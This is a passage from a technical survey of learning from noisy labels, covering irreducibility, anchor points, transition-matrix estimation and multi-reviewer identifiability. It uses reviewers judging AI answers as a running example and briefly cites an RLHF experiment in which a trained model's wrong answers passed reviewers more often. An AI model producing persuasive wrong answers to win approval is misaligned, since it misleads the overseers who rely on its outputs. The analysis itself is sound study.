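π₀ + κ₀π₁ ≤ κ₀ and π₁ + κ₁π₀ ≤ κ₁,

with neither share negative. These pairs fill a quadrilateral, one corner of which is (0, 0), where every label is correct. The mutually irreducible solution is the opposite corner, where both conditions hold with equality. It has the largest total contamination, π₀ + π₁, of any pair that fits. It also places the true classes as far apart as possible, since P₁ − P₀ = (P̃₁ − P̃₀)/(1 − π₀ − π₁). Blanchard and colleagues call this maximal denoising.

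If irreducibility fails, the method overstates the total contamination. One of the shares can still come out too low, as π₁ did above, but neither flip rate can. In the earlier example where η̃(x) ranged from 0.2 to 0.9, mutual irreducibility sets ρ₋ and ρ₊ to their maximum values, 0.2 and 0.1. Where η̃(x) = 0.5, the clean posterior is then 0.43 instead of a range of possible values.

Noisy data cannot show that the irreducibility assumption is false. Any two different observed distributions have exactly one mutually irreducible solution, so the method always returns an answer, even when that answer is wrong. Justifying the assumption therefore requires knowledge of the true classes.

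Blanchard and colleagues also argue that the condition is necessary, in a limited sense. They consider rules that take the two observed distributions and return contamination shares and true distributions that fit, and they impose four requirements:

- The rule gives an answer for every pair of distinct observed distributions.
- Exchanging the names of the classes exchanges the answers.
- The recovered shares change continuously as the actual shares change.
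- If the rule returns a pair of true distributions in some case, it returns the same pair after a little contamination between them.

Only the rule that picks the mutually irreducible solution meets all four requirements. This result concerns general-purpose rules and does not imply that real classes are mutually irreducible. A rule designed only for normal distributions could recover classes that are not mutually irreducible, but it would not meet the first requirement. The logistic model of Zhang, Tian and Li does not meet that requirement either.

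### Anchor points

P₀ and P₁ are mutually irreducible exactly when the clean posterior η(x) comes arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1. At an anchor point, η(x) must equal 0 or 1, which is a stronger condition. For two normal distributions with different means and equal variances, η(x) follows a logistic curve that approaches 0 and 1 without reaching either, so the classes are mutually irreducible but have no anchor points.

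An anchor point makes estimation easier because it reveals a whole row of the transition matrix. If x certainly belongs to class i, then

P(Ỹ = j | x) = Σₖ T_kj P(Y = k | x) = T_ij,

since every term except the one for class i is zero. In the first example, every answer at record C is correct and reviewers accept 630 of 770, so 1 − ρ₊ = 0.818. Every answer at record A is wrong and they accept 80 of 720, so ρ₋ = 0.111. Class-conditional noise then allows the learner to use these rates at record B, whereas under instance-dependent noise each would apply only at its own record.

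The learner usually doesn't know which inputs are anchor points. The standard method estimates the noisy posterior and, for each class, picks the input with the highest estimated probability of that class's label. If anchor points exist and members of each class receive its label more often than members of any other class do, the true probability of a class's noisy label is highest at an anchor point for that class.

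If a class has no anchor point, the method still picks an input and treats it as one. Its estimate is then a blend of several rows, weighted by the clean posterior of that input. In the example with convincing wrong answers, record C has the highest acceptance rate, 74.4%, but 10% of its answers are wrong. Taking this rate as 1 − ρ₊ gives ρ₊ = 25.6%, when the true rate is 18.2%. The smallest ratio produced the same error.

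Even a small error in the transition matrix can change a prediction. *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* (2019) gives an example with five classes. With the true matrix, the clean posterior at one input is 0.30 for the fourth class and 0.25 for the third. Changing two entries, which alters the matrix by 2% overall, shifts these to 0.26 and 0.28, so the learner picks the third class. The paper proposes estimating an initial matrix from the inputs with the most confident predictions, then adjusting it while training the classifier. It reports better accuracy than earlier methods, but Li, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Provably End-to-end Label-Noise Learning without Anchor Points*, point out that such adjustments are not guaranteed to lead to the true matrix.

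### The smallest matrix that fits

Li and colleagues give conditions under which the transition matrix T is identifiable without anchor points. At every input, the vector of noisy label probabilities is a weighted average of the rows of T, with the clean posterior as the weights. For three classes, the rows are the corners of a triangle that contains all the noisy vectors, and the vector for an anchor point lies on a corner. Without anchor points, many triangles enclose the same vectors, and they choose the one with the smallest area.

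One method trains a network and a matrix together so that the network's output, multiplied by the matrix, predicts the noisy labels. A penalty on the logarithm of the matrix's determinant keeps the determinant small. For two classes the determinant is 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋, so a smaller determinant means a higher total flip rate. Choosing the matrix with the smallest determinant that still fits the noisy labels is therefore equivalent to maximal denoising.

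This choice is correct if the clean posteriors are "sufficiently scattered". To define this condition for K classes, let R be the set of vectors v whose entries sum to at least √(K − 1) times the Euclidean length of v.

- Some set of inputs has clean posteriors whose combinations with non-negative weights include all of R.
- No other set of K perpendicular axes, apart from a reordering of the original ones, has non-negative combinations that include all of those posteriors.

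For three classes, the possible clean posteriors form a triangle, and R corresponds to the circle that touches all three sides. The posteriors must spread out enough to surround this circle. Suppose every input has a 75% probability of belonging to one class and a 25% probability of belonging to another, and all six such combinations occur. No input is an anchor point, but the condition holds. The condition fails if the larger probability is two thirds or less.

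Along each side of the triangle, one class has probability zero, and the circle touches all three sides. The condition therefore still requires, for each class, some inputs that certainly do not belong to it. With only two classes, such inputs certainly belong to the other class, so the condition requires anchor points.

### Irreducibility with many classes

With more than two classes, irreducibility between each pair is not enough. Suppose there are four records. Class 1 is split equally between the first two, class 2 between the last two, and class 3 between the middle two. No class contains a share of any other, but an equal mixture of classes 1 and 2 is spread equally over all four records, so the half on the middle two could be class 3.

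Katz-Samuels, Blanchard and Scott (2019), in *Decontamination of Mutual Contamination Models*, rule this out by assuming joint irreducibility, which means that no mixture of some of the classes contains any mixture of the others as a component. Equivalently, if a weighted sum of the classes' distributions is itself a distribution, none of the weights is negative. This holds if each class has a positive probability of producing inputs in some region where no other class can. Such regions aren't necessary, since normal distributions with a common variance and different means are jointly irreducible even though they all cover the same inputs.

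For recovery, the matrix of contamination shares, which has one row for each observed class, must also have an inverse with positive entries on the diagonal and no positive entries elsewhere. The learner can then recover each true class by subtracting suitable multiples of the other observed classes from the corresponding observed class. The matrix meets this condition, for example, if every observed class contains some amount of the same background mixture.

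Even a little noise can violate the condition on the matrix. Suppose there are three classes, and each observed class is 90% its own true class and 10% the next, with the first following the third. The inverse of the matrix then has positive entries off the diagonal. The first observed class contains nothing from the third true class, but the other two observed classes do, so the learner cannot subtract any amount of them from the first. The procedure returns the observed classes unchanged, as if there were no noise.

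Katz-Samuels and colleagues have a more elaborate algorithm that needs only joint irreducibility and linearly independent columns in the matrix. It recovers the true distributions but doesn't determine which class each one belongs to. In the circular example, the learner can match distributions to classes if it knows that most labels are correct. Joint irreducibility also helps with unlabelled mixtures. *Identifiability and Estimation for Unlabeled Finite Mixtures under Marginal Independence* (2026) combines observed mixtures so that some components cancel out. If the remaining components are jointly irreducible, they are the extreme points of the set of distributions that the learner can form this way, and are therefore identifiable.

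### How quickly the estimates converge

The smallest ratio is hard to estimate from a finite sample. A record with no accepted answers in the sample has an estimated ratio of zero, even if reviewers would accept some answers with that record in a larger sample. Blanchard and colleagues describe an estimator that searches over groups of inputs instead. For each group, it adds a margin for sampling error to the numerator and subtracts a margin from the denominator, so small groups rarely produce the lowest ratio. The estimate is at least κ* with high probability and converges to κ* for any two distributions.

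The speed of convergence depends on the distributions. No estimator can guarantee a fixed rate for all of them, because the lowest ratios may occur only among inputs that are almost never in the sample. The error shrinks as √(log n / n) under the stronger condition that each class has a region of inputs the other class cannot produce. Sanderson and Scott consider this condition reasonable for many real problems. For example, each class of handwritten digits includes examples that nobody could mistake for another digit.

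To estimate κ* in practice, Blanchard and colleagues trained a classifier on the noisy labels and plotted its true positive rate against its false positive rate. For the best possible classifier, the slope at the right-hand end of this curve is κ*. They compared estimates from this slope with estimates from the highest and lowest values of the estimated noisy posterior.

| Data | True π₀, π₁ | From the slope | From the extremes of η̃ |
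|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic waveforms | 0.10, 0.25 | 0.098, 0.279 | 0.192, 0.139 |
| Synthetic waveforms | 0.15, 0.05 | 0.144, 0.059 | 0.037, 0.083 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.10, 0.25 | 0.133, 0.257 | 0.107, 0.056 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.15, 0.05 | 0.163, 0.060 | 0.019, 0.048 |
| Nuclear particles | unknown | 0.010, 0.064 | 0.015, 0.001 |

The estimates from the slope have an average error of about 0.014 where the true shares are known. Those from the extremes are much worse, partly because the printed formulas for this method have π₀ and π₁ the wrong way round, apparently by mistake. On the three-record example, they return 0.1 and 0.2 instead of 0.2 and 0.1. Swapping each pair in the last column puts the larger share in the right place in all four known cases. It also makes the estimates for the nuclear data consistent with physical considerations, which suggest that π₀ is the smaller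 share.

Even after the swap, the average error is about 0.06 because of poor estimates of the noisy posterior. In the last digits experiment, 31% of the estimated posteriors were below the lowest value that the true noisy posterior could take, and 7% were above the highest. A method that relies on the extremes is especially sensitive to such overconfidence.

### Averaging over many confident inputs

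*Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* estimates each row of the matrix from a set of inputs, rather than relying on the estimated posterior at any single input. For each class j, it learns a rule that accepts at least a fraction γ of all inputs, with as few labels other than j among them as possible. The label frequencies among the accepted inputs are the estimates of row j. To limit overfitting, the method learns candidate rules on one half of the data, then chooses between them and counts the labels on the other half.

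With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of every entry in the row is at most

C(R + ε) + √(2 log(K/δ) / m).

This bound applies to a given rule that accepts m fresh examples. R is the smallest possible share of other true classes among the accepted inputs, and ε measures how far the learned rule falls short of the best one. C is 2 divided by the difference between the rate at which class j receives label j and the highest rate at which any other class receives it. With ten classes and 95% confidence, the sampling term is 0.33 for 100 accepted inputs and 0.10 for 1,000.

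Accepting more inputs reduces the sampling error but lets in more members of other classes. In the first example, a rule that accepts only record C gives the correct value of 0.818 for 1 − ρ₊. Record C contains 38.5% of the answers, so a rule that has to accept at least half of them must accept record B too. Reviewers accept 920 of the 1,280 answers in these two records, and the estimate falls to 0.719. When a class has no anchor points and η(x) stays away from 1, R cannot shrink to zero, so some bias may remain however many labels the learner has.

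If R shrinks in proportion to γ, the best choice of γ gives an error of order n^(−1/3), so halving the error takes eight times as many labels. If R shrinks faster, the rate approaches n^(−1/2), at which halving the error takes four times as many. These rates assume that the learned rule is close to the best one. The noisy posterior at a single point is far harder to estimate. The estimate's error can shrink as slowly as n^(−α/(2α + d)), where d is the number of input dimensions and α measures how smooth the posterior is. With α = 1 and d = 10, halving the error takes 4,096 times as many labels.

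The paper proposes two ways of finding the rule. The first sets a threshold on a classifier's score, so the classifier has to rank inputs correctly but need not estimate probabilities. The published guarantee for this version is very loose. No entry of the matrix can be wrong by more than 1, but with ten classes and 95% confidence, the guarantee's sampling term stays above 1 until the rule accepts roughly 20,000 inputs. The second trains a series of classifiers, each with a different penalty for rejecting an input, and has a much tighter guarantee.

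In experiments on images of letters and digits, the errors of both versions fell as the sample grew, at about the same pace as those of a benchmark method that started from the true matrix. The error of the method that picks single anchor points stopped falling. Both versions solve a separate problem for each class and may be less accurate for rare classes, which provide fewer confident inputs.

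## Assuming that error rates vary with the input in a restricted way

Learners can use anchor points to find the flip rates at every input if the rates are constant, but only at the anchor points themselves if the rates vary freely. Many methods let T(x) vary but assume a rule for inferring the flip rates at inputs where the learner can't measure them from the rates at inputs where it can.

### Flip rates built up from parts

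Xia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Part-dependent Label Noise*, start from psychological evidence that people recognise objects by their parts. They approximate the transition matrix by a weighted sum,

T(x) ≈ h₁(x)P¹ + … + h_r(x)Pʳ,

where each Pʲ is the transition matrix for one part, and the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Many combinations of weights and part matrices give the same T(x). To choose between them, Xia and colleagues assume that the right weights are those that best reconstruct the input itself from its parts.

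The learner first trains a network on the noisy labels and uses the network's internal features to represent each input. It factorises these features into r parts and weights for each input. It then estimates one row of T(x) at each anchor point and finds the part matrices that best reproduce those rows. This requires at least r anchor points for each class.

For example, suppose each answer is a weighted combination of two parts. Two anchor points for wrong answers have weights (0.8, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.7), and reviewers accept 28% of the answers at the first and 48% at the second. Solving the two resulting equations gives acceptance rates of 20% and 60% for the parts, so a wrong answer with equal weights has ρ₋(x) = 0.4. If the learner knows the anchor points and their weights are linearly independent, the solution is unique, so the flip rates are identifiable under the two assumptions.

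The assumption about the weights is strong. A false step may take up one line of a long proof and contribute little to reconstructing it, yet determine whether a reviewer makes a mistake. The anchor points are also doubtful if the learner has to find them by picking inputs with the highest noisy posteriors. When flip rates vary, an input with η(x) = 0.9 and no label errors has a noisy posterior of 0.9, while a true anchor point with a flip rate of 0.2 has only 0.8. To compensate, Xia and colleagues adjust the estimated matrices during training, again without a guarantee.

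### Starting from the most probable true class

*Estimating Instance-dependent Bayes-label Transition Matrix using a Deep Neural Network* avoids the need for anchor points by modelling the transition from the most probable true class to the noisy label. It assumes that, for every class y, members of other classes are labelled y with probability at most ρ_max, a known bound. The noisy probability of y, meaning the probability that input x is labelled y, is then at most η_y(x) + ρ_max(1 − η_y(x)), where η_y(x) is the clean probability that x belongs to y. This is at most (1 + ρ_max)/2 when η_y(x) is one half or less, so y must be the most probable true class of any input whose noisy probability for y exceeds (1 + ρ_max)/2.

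The method trains a second network on the inputs that pass the threshold, called distilled examples, to predict transition probabilities. It then trains the classifier on all the data by forward correction, which multiplies the classifier's output by the estimated transition matrix before comparing it with the noisy labels.

The guarantee covers only the labels of the distilled examples, and only if the bound is right. The bound cannot be estimated from the noisy labels. In the paper's simulations, the noise had a bound of 0.6, but the algorithm used 0.3 to avoid tuning. Using the smaller bound lowers the threshold from 0.8 to 0.65. An input with a clean probability of 0.2 for a class can then pass the threshold, because its noisy probability can be as high as 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.68.

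The paper assumes that the same patterns cause errors on the other inputs, and supports this with experiments. But the distilled examples are an unrepresentative sample. On each of them, labellers choose the most probable true class at least 65% of the time, so the second network is never trained on inputs where they usually miss that class. It has to extrapolate to those inputs, which are the ones where correction matters most.

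### Smoothness across nearby inputs

Cheng and colleagues assume that the closer two inputs are, the more similar their transition matrices are. They extract distilled examples in the same way and train a network to predict the matrix T(x), adding a penalty when neighbouring inputs with the same noisy label have different matrices. They write that T(x) "should be uniquely determined" given unlimited data, but they don't prove it.

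Smoothness alone can't determine T(x). Suppose length ℓ runs from 0 for the shortest answers to 1 for the longest, and reviewers' acceptance rate rises with length as η̃(ℓ) = 0.3 + 0.4ℓ. All three accounts in the table fit this acceptance rate.

| Account | η(ℓ) | ρ₊(ℓ) | ρ₋(ℓ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers make no mistakes | 0.3 + 0.4ℓ | 0 | 0 |
| Reviewers misjudge 30% of all answers | ℓ | 0.3 | 0.3 |
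| Every answer is wrong | 0 | 0 | 0.3 + 0.4ℓ |

The flip rates are constant in the first two accounts, and in the third they change no faster than the acceptance rate. A smoothness assumption limits how quickly the flip rates change but does not restrict their level. Even constant rates, which are as smooth as possible, are not identifiable without a further assumption like the one Zhang and colleagues make.

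Smoothness is useful once the learner knows the rates somewhere. If ρ₋ is 0.1 at an anchor point and changes by at most 0.4 per unit of length, then half a unit away it lies between 0 and 0.3. In the method of Cheng and colleagues, the distilled examples have to supply the level, so the method inherits the doubts about ρ_max. (Smoothness can also justify treating neighbours' labels as repeated labels for one input, which is a different use of the assumption.)

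Cheng and colleagues add a second term that pushes the transition matrices of neighbouring inputs apart when their noisy labels differ. This is hard to reconcile with their assumption, because two nearly identical inputs of the same class, each with a flip rate of 0.4, receive different labels 48% of the time by chance, even though their matrices are almost the same.

### Confidence scores

*Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* asks for more data instead of a simpler T(x). Each label comes with a score, the probability that the label is right given the input. With two classes, let r₊(x) be the probability that a positive label at x is right and r₋(x) the probability that a negative label is right. True positives are either correctly labelled positive or wrongly labelled negative, so

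η(x) = r₊(x) η̃(x) + (1 − r₋(x)) (1 − η̃(x)).

Suppose reviewers accept 70% of 1,000 answers, and r₊ = 0.9 and r₋ = 0.6. Of the 700 accepted answers, 630 are correct. Of the 300 rejected answers, 40% are correct, which adds 120. The clean posterior is therefore 0.63 + 0.12 = 0.75. Reviewers reject 120 of the 750 correct answers, so the flip rate ρ₊ is 0.16, and accept 70 of the 250 wrong ones, so ρ₋ is 0.28. If both scores are accurate at every input, η(x) is identifiable by this calculation, with no restriction on how the flip rates vary.

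A single labelled example has a score only for the label it received. If the learner knows that r₊ = 0.9 but not r₋, then η(x) can be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.93. With enough examples, the learner could estimate both scores as functions of the input, but the paper fills the gap differently:

1. It trains a network on the noisy labels to estimate the noisy posterior.
2. For the class i of the observed label, it calculates the probability that a true member keeps its label, as T_ii(x) = r(x) P(Ỹ = i | x) / P(Y = i | x). The denominator is unknown, so the method starts by setting the ratio of the two posteriors to 1, then updates it from the classifier's own predictions after each pass through the data.
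3. For every other class, it uses the average of that class's values.
4. It assumes that once a label is wrong, which wrong class it names depends only on the true class, and estimates these proportions at anchor points.

The paper's comparison of methods lists T(x) as identifiable. That claim doesn't cover the averages in the third step, which are a convenient substitute for the missing scores.

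Overconfidence is a more basic problem. If reviewers claim to be certain of every verdict, both scores are 1 and the formula returns η(x) = η̃(x), which leaves the labelling errors uncorrected. If both scores are too high by the same amount c, the estimate of η(x) is off by c(2η̃(x) − 1), which moves it toward the more common label. With c = 0.2 and η̃(x) = 0.7, the estimate is 0.08 too high.

The error is larger when overconfidence affects one label more than the other. Suppose that 70% of reviewers accept a set of persuasive answers, but only 30% of the accepted answers are correct, and r₋ = 0.9. The clean posterior is then 0.21 + 0.03 = 0.24. If the reviewers report 90% confidence in their acceptances, the learner calculates 0.63 + 0.03 = 0.66 and picks the wrong class. The noisy labels are the same whether or not the reported confidence is accurate, so detecting the problem requires verified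 labels.

The paper tests inaccurate scores by adding random errors with a mean of zero, then cutting off values below 0 and above 1. Accuracy holds up well, but η(x) is linear in the scores, so random errors largely cancel out, whereas errors from overconfidence do not. The cut-off also pulls scores towards one half on average, which makes high scores too low.

On Clothing1M, the method reached 73.35% accuracy, compared with 70.11% for the best of four alternatives. The dataset has no confidence scores, so the researchers produced them with a classifier trained and calibrated on verified labels. The alternatives did not have this information.

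### Confusing inputs

Wang, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Tackling Instance-Dependent Label Noise via a Universal Probabilistic Model*, assume that labellers make mistakes only on inputs that confuse them. With probability c(x), the input is confusing and the label carries no information about the true class. Otherwise the label is correct. If g(x) is the probability that a confused labeller answers "positive", then

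η̃(x) = (1 − c(x)) η(x) + c(x) g(x).

The flip rates are ρ₊(x) = c(x)(1 − g(x)) and ρ₋(x) = c(x)g(x), and they add up to c(x).

With two classes, any two flip rates with a sum between 0 and 1 fit this model, with c(x) equal to their sum and g(x) equal to ρ₋(x) divided by that sum. The clean posterior is therefore as ambiguous as under the general model. With more classes, the model requires a given wrong label to be equally likely for every other true class. For example, a confused labeller would have to call a deer a horse as often as they call a lorry a horse.

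Wang and colleagues restrict the model further by setting g(x) equal to the observed noisy posterior η̃(x). Taken literally, this makes η(x) = η̃(x) whenever c(x) is below 1, so label errors in the two directions cancel out and the noisy posterior needs no correction. If c(x) = 1, the labels contain no information and η(x) can be anything. Neither case describes reviewers who accept most wrong answers of a certain kind but can still partly tell right from wrong.

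The algorithm gives each training example its own confusing probability, which starts near zero. It estimates the true labels from the noisy labels and the network's predictions, then updates the network and the confusing probabilities, and repeats these two steps. Wang and colleagues don't prove identifiability, and the data can't determine all the parameters because the method adds one for every label. The method relies on the fact that networks tend to learn regular patterns before they fit individual wrong labels. If labellers' mistakes also follow a regular pattern, the network can learn those mistakes too.

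On Clothing1M, the method reached 74.02%, compared with 73.49% for the best earlier method. Both figures are the best test accuracies reached, which tend to overstate performance. Verified labels helped far more than the noise model did. Adding 50,000 of them raised the method's accuracy to 77.55%, and fine-tuning on them instead raised it to 80.68%.

### What the benchmark results show

The table compares ordinary training with three of the methods, using figures from each method's own paper. The results date from 2020 to 2022 and are now mainly of historical interest.

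| Assumption | CIFAR-10, half the labels wrong in simulation: ordinary training | With the method | Clothing1M: ordinary training | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-dependent noise | 38.86% | 53.98% | 68.88% | 71.67% |
| Transition from the most probable class | 51.54% | 60.33% | 68.88% | 73.39% |
| Smooth transition matrices | 58.93% | 73.77% | 68.94% | 73.34% |

The gains are much smaller on Clothing1M, where the labelling errors are real. A 2019 method that assumes constant error rates reached 70.97% accuracy, only 0.7 points below the part-dependent method. Adding smooth transition matrices to DivideMix, which treats suspect examples as unlabelled, raised its accuracy from 74.67% to 74.82%.

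Results from different papers are not comparable. Cheng and colleagues re-ran the part-dependent method on CIFAR-10 with half the labels wrong and got 64.58% accuracy, over ten points above the original result. Even their ordinary training beat that original result.

Even a correct transition matrix may not help much. In *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*, Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026) tested forward correction with the true matrix. Accuracy peaked early in training, then fell to the level reached without correction. They attribute this to a large network eventually fitting each label separately. For an input labelled positive, the corrected loss is −log(ρ₋ + (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)p), where p is the network's probability for the positive class. This loss is lowest at p = 1, so the network predicts the observed label with full confidence, as it would without the correction. Identifying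 T(x) therefore matters only if something also stops the network from memorising the labels.

Assuming a constant matrix of error rates is simpler but doesn't avoid the problem. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) finds that methods that estimate such a matrix do much worse when errors depend on the image than when they are uniform.

### Why simulated noise does not test the assumption

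As with the Isotron experiment, high accuracy on noise generated to satisfy an assumption is no evidence that human errors satisfy it. One simulation in the confidence-score paper varies the flip rate with the input but chooses the wrong class at random, as the method requires. In the paper's tests on photographs, a single calibrated classifier produces both the labels and the scores, which rules out serious overconfidence.

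A less obvious limitation of the simulated noise in the table is that each example's flip rate doesn't depend on the image. Xia and colleagues introduced the recipe, which the other two papers reuse or modify. It draws the flip rate at random from a bell curve around the target rate, and the image affects only which wrong label the example receives. With two classes there is only one wrong label, so the recipe would produce uniform noise. A method can therefore do well on this benchmark without learning which images people find hard.

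The kind of simulation also affects which methods appear to work. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* generates errors by blurring or otherwise degrading the inputs before a group of classifiers labels them. DivideMix and another popular method, Co-Teaching, fail in some of these settings, but not at similar noise levels when the errors come from less reliable classifiers.

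Some recent papers report results on both simulated noise and human labels, including *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026), which uses the human labels in CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N. *Step-E* (2025) uses only human labels because simple simulations match real errors poorly. Human labels are a better test of a method's accuracy, but a method with a wrong noise model can still produce an accurate classifier, since good features or early stopping may explain the result. To test the noise model, researchers could group inputs by their predicted flip rates and use verified labels to check whether labellers' actual error rates match.

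## Collecting several labels for each input

If a learner has no good reason to restrict how the flip rates vary, it can instead collect more labels for each input. Suppose three reviewers independently judge each of 1,000 answers with the record x, and each reviewer accepts 70% of them. Three accounts from earlier sections fit this acceptance rate equally well. For each account, the table shows how many answers all three, two, one or none of the reviewers would accept.

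| Account | All three | Two | One | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answers correct, ρ₊ = 0.3 | 343 | 441 | 189 | 27 |
| 70% correct, ρ₊ = 0.1, ρ₋ = 0.233 | 514 | 208 | 142 | 136 |
| 60% correct, ρ₊ = 0.1, ρ₋ = 0.4 | 463 | 261 | 189 | 87 |

When every answer is correct, the three reviewers of an answer agree only as often as chance predicts. They agree more often when some answers are wrong, because all three are then responding to the same hidden fact, whether that answer is correct.

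The pattern of agreement is enough to recover the flip rates. Let m₁, m₂ and m₃ be the probabilities that one, two and three given reviewers all accept an answer. In the last row of the table these are 0.7, 0.55 and 0.463. Write a = 1 − ρ₊ for the acceptance rate of correct answers and b = ρ₋ for that of wrong ones. Then

a + b = (m₃ − m₁m₂) / (m₂ − m₁²) = 0.078 / 0.06 = 1.3 and ab = (a + b)m₁ − m₂ = 0.36.

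The only two numbers with this sum and product are 0.9 and 0.4. Since the flip rates add up to less than 1, a must be the larger, so ρ₊ = 0.1, ρ₋ = 0.4 and η(x) = (0.7 − 0.4)/0.5 = 0.6. This required no verified labels and no assumptions about other inputs.

### Kruskal's condition and the three-label theorem

The general result comes from Joseph Kruskal's work in the 1970s on three-way arrays of numbers. Suppose a hidden variable has K classes, each with positive probability, and a learner observes p variables that are independent of one another once the class is known. Each observed variable has a matrix whose rows give its distribution for each class. The Kruskal rank of a matrix, written Kr, is the largest number k such that every set of k rows is linearly independent. The class probabilities and all the matrices are identifiable, up to the names of the classes, if

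Kr(M₁) + … + Kr(M_p) ≥ 2K + p − 1.

Liu and colleagues apply this to noisy labels at a single input. The hidden variable is the true label, and the matrix for each noisy label is T(x). They call a label informative if T(x) has full rank, which means its Kruskal rank is K. With three informative labels, the left side of the condition is 3K and the right side is 2K + 2, so the condition holds for any K of two or more.

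With two labels, the left side of Kruskal's condition is 2K and the right side is 2K + 1, so the condition fails. This doesn't prove that two labels are too few, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Liu and colleagues use an example to show that two are too few. In one account, 70% of answers are correct and both flip rates are 0.2. In another, 80% are correct, ρ₊ = 0.242 and ρ₋ = 0.07. In both accounts, a reviewer accepts 62% of the answers and two reviewers both accept 46%. A third reviewer makes it possible to distinguish the accounts, because all three accept 36.1% of answers under the first and 34.8% under the second. Detecting such a small gap reliably would take several hundred answers with the same record.

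The theorem assumes that the three labels are independent given the input and its true class, and that they share one transition matrix. Kruskal's condition doesn't require a shared matrix, so the three labellers can be a strict reviewer, a lenient one and an automatic grader, as long as the learner knows which labeller produced each label.

### Why another result asks for 2C − 1 labels

*Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2023) gives a stricter condition of at least 2C − 1 labels per input, where C is the number of classes. For two classes, both results require three labels. For ten classes, the earlier result still requires three, but this one requires 19. For WebVision, an image dataset with 1,000 classes, it requires 1,999.

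The difference comes from the full-rank assumption, which Nguyen, Do and Carneiro drop. Suppose the classes are cats, dogs and foxes. Labellers name cats and dogs correctly 90% of the time and otherwise mistake one for the other, but they don't know what a fox is and call it a cat or a dog equally often. The row for foxes in T(x) is the average of the other two, so T(x) does not have full rank. The learner has five unknowns: two class shares and the rate at which labellers call each of the three classes a cat. Three labels per animal supply only three independent numbers, the probabilities that one, two and three labels all say "cat", so five labels are needed to supply five.

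Vandermeulen and Scott prove in *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples* (2015) that 2C − 1 observations per group always suffice, and that for any number of classes some mixture needs that many, so the larger requirement is a worst case. *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples* (2022) connects it to the three-label theorem by showing that if every set of k rows is linearly independent, n labels are enough when (k − 1)n ≥ 2C − 1. For ten classes, this gives three labels at full rank, seven if every set of four rows is independent, and 19 if the rows are merely all different.

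According to *Consistent Estimation of Identifiable Nonparametric Mixture Models from Grouped Observations* (2020), two observations suffice if the distributions are jointly irreducible. This result doesn't help with ordinary labels, where the possible labels are the classes themselves. Joint irreducibility would then require each class to have a label that its members always receive and members of other classes never receive, so there would be no errors to correct.

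Nguyen, Do and Carneiro object that full rank is hard to interpret as a property of an annotator. Full rank means that no class's pattern of labels can be reproduced by combining those of other classes. This is often plausible for a few distinct classes but much less so for 1,000.

### When the truth at an input is settled

Both theorems require every class to have positive probability at x. When the truth about an answer is settled, one class has probability zero.

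Suppose 70% of reviewers accept such an answer. The answer may be correct, with ρ₊(x) = 0.3, or wrong, with ρ₋(x) = 0.7. If it is wrong, ρ₊(x) could be, say, 0.2, so that the flip rates add up to 0.9 and satisfy the usual assumption. In both cases, each new reviewer independently accepts the answer with probability 0.7, so about 700 out of a thousand reviewers would accept it.

The formula for a + b fails here because its denominator, m₂ − m₁², equals η(x)(1 − η(x))(1 − ρ₊(x) − ρ₋(x))², which is zero when η(x) is 0 or 1. The denominator measures how much more often two reviewers agree than they would by chance. If the labels are informative and reviewers agree no more often than chance, a learner can conclude that η(x) is 0 or 1, but not which.

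Assuming that both flip rates are below one half would resolve the ambiguity, since the majority label would then be right. But in the RLHF experiment, some wrong answers had flip rates above one half.

### What pooling inputs assumes

The learner has to pool different answers that share a record so that both classes have positive probability. The three labels on each answer then share one hidden true label, which varies between answers. This works if the noise is class-conditional within the pool.

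Suppose this fails for the wrong answers in the last row of the table. Half of them are persuasive and half are clumsy, and reviewers accept the persuasive ones 70% of the time and the clumsy ones 10% of the time. The average ρ₋ is still 0.4, but m₂ rises to 0.586 and m₃ to 0.506. The equations now return an acceptance rate of 0.87 for correct answers and 0.13 for wrong ones, when the true rate for wrong ones is 0.4. They also return a clean posterior of 0.77 instead of 0.6, because the learner has counted most of the persuasive wrong answers as correct.

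The model fits the three labels perfectly because it has three unknowns and the data supply three numbers. A fourth reviewer would allow only a weak check, because all four reviewers accept 44.2% of the answers and the mistaken model predicts 43.9%.

Crowdsourcing models pool inputs in this way. Dawson and Polikar (2021), in *Rethinking Noisy Label Models*, trace them to Dawid and Skene, who in 1979 modelled each labeller with an unobserved table of error rates. The usual fitting method alternates between estimating the true labels from the current error rates and re-estimating the error rates from those labels. The model has no term for the difficulty of an individual item. A later model, GLAD, adds one difficulty number per item and one ability number per labeller, but *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) notes that it assumes symmetric errors. In GLAD, a harder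 item moves a competent labeller's accuracy towards 50% but never below it, so the model cannot represent an item that misleads most competent labellers.

Medical statisticians faced the same problem when they judged diagnostic tests without a gold standard, a test known to be right. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* uses a design due to Hui and Walter, which needs only two tests but applies them in two populations. The disease must be more common in one population than in the other, each test must be equally accurate in both, and the tests must be independent given the animal's true status. Each population supplies three free numbers, making six in total for the six unknowns: two prevalences and two error rates for each test.

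This is consistent with the three-label theorem, because the population an animal belongs to acts as a third observation. It gives information about whether the animal has the disease but, by assumption, none about the test results once disease status is known. The same design would suit two reviewers judging answers from a strong model and a weak one, if each reviewer were equally reliable on both. The RLHF experiment, in which reviewers passed more wrong answers after the model was trained, gives reason to doubt that assumption.

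### When labellers share a cue

Independence is the hardest condition to meet. Suppose that on hard inputs, annotators rely on a cue, such as how confident an answer sounds, that agrees with the truth 60% of the time. Three annotators each independently report what the cue indicates with probability 0.95.

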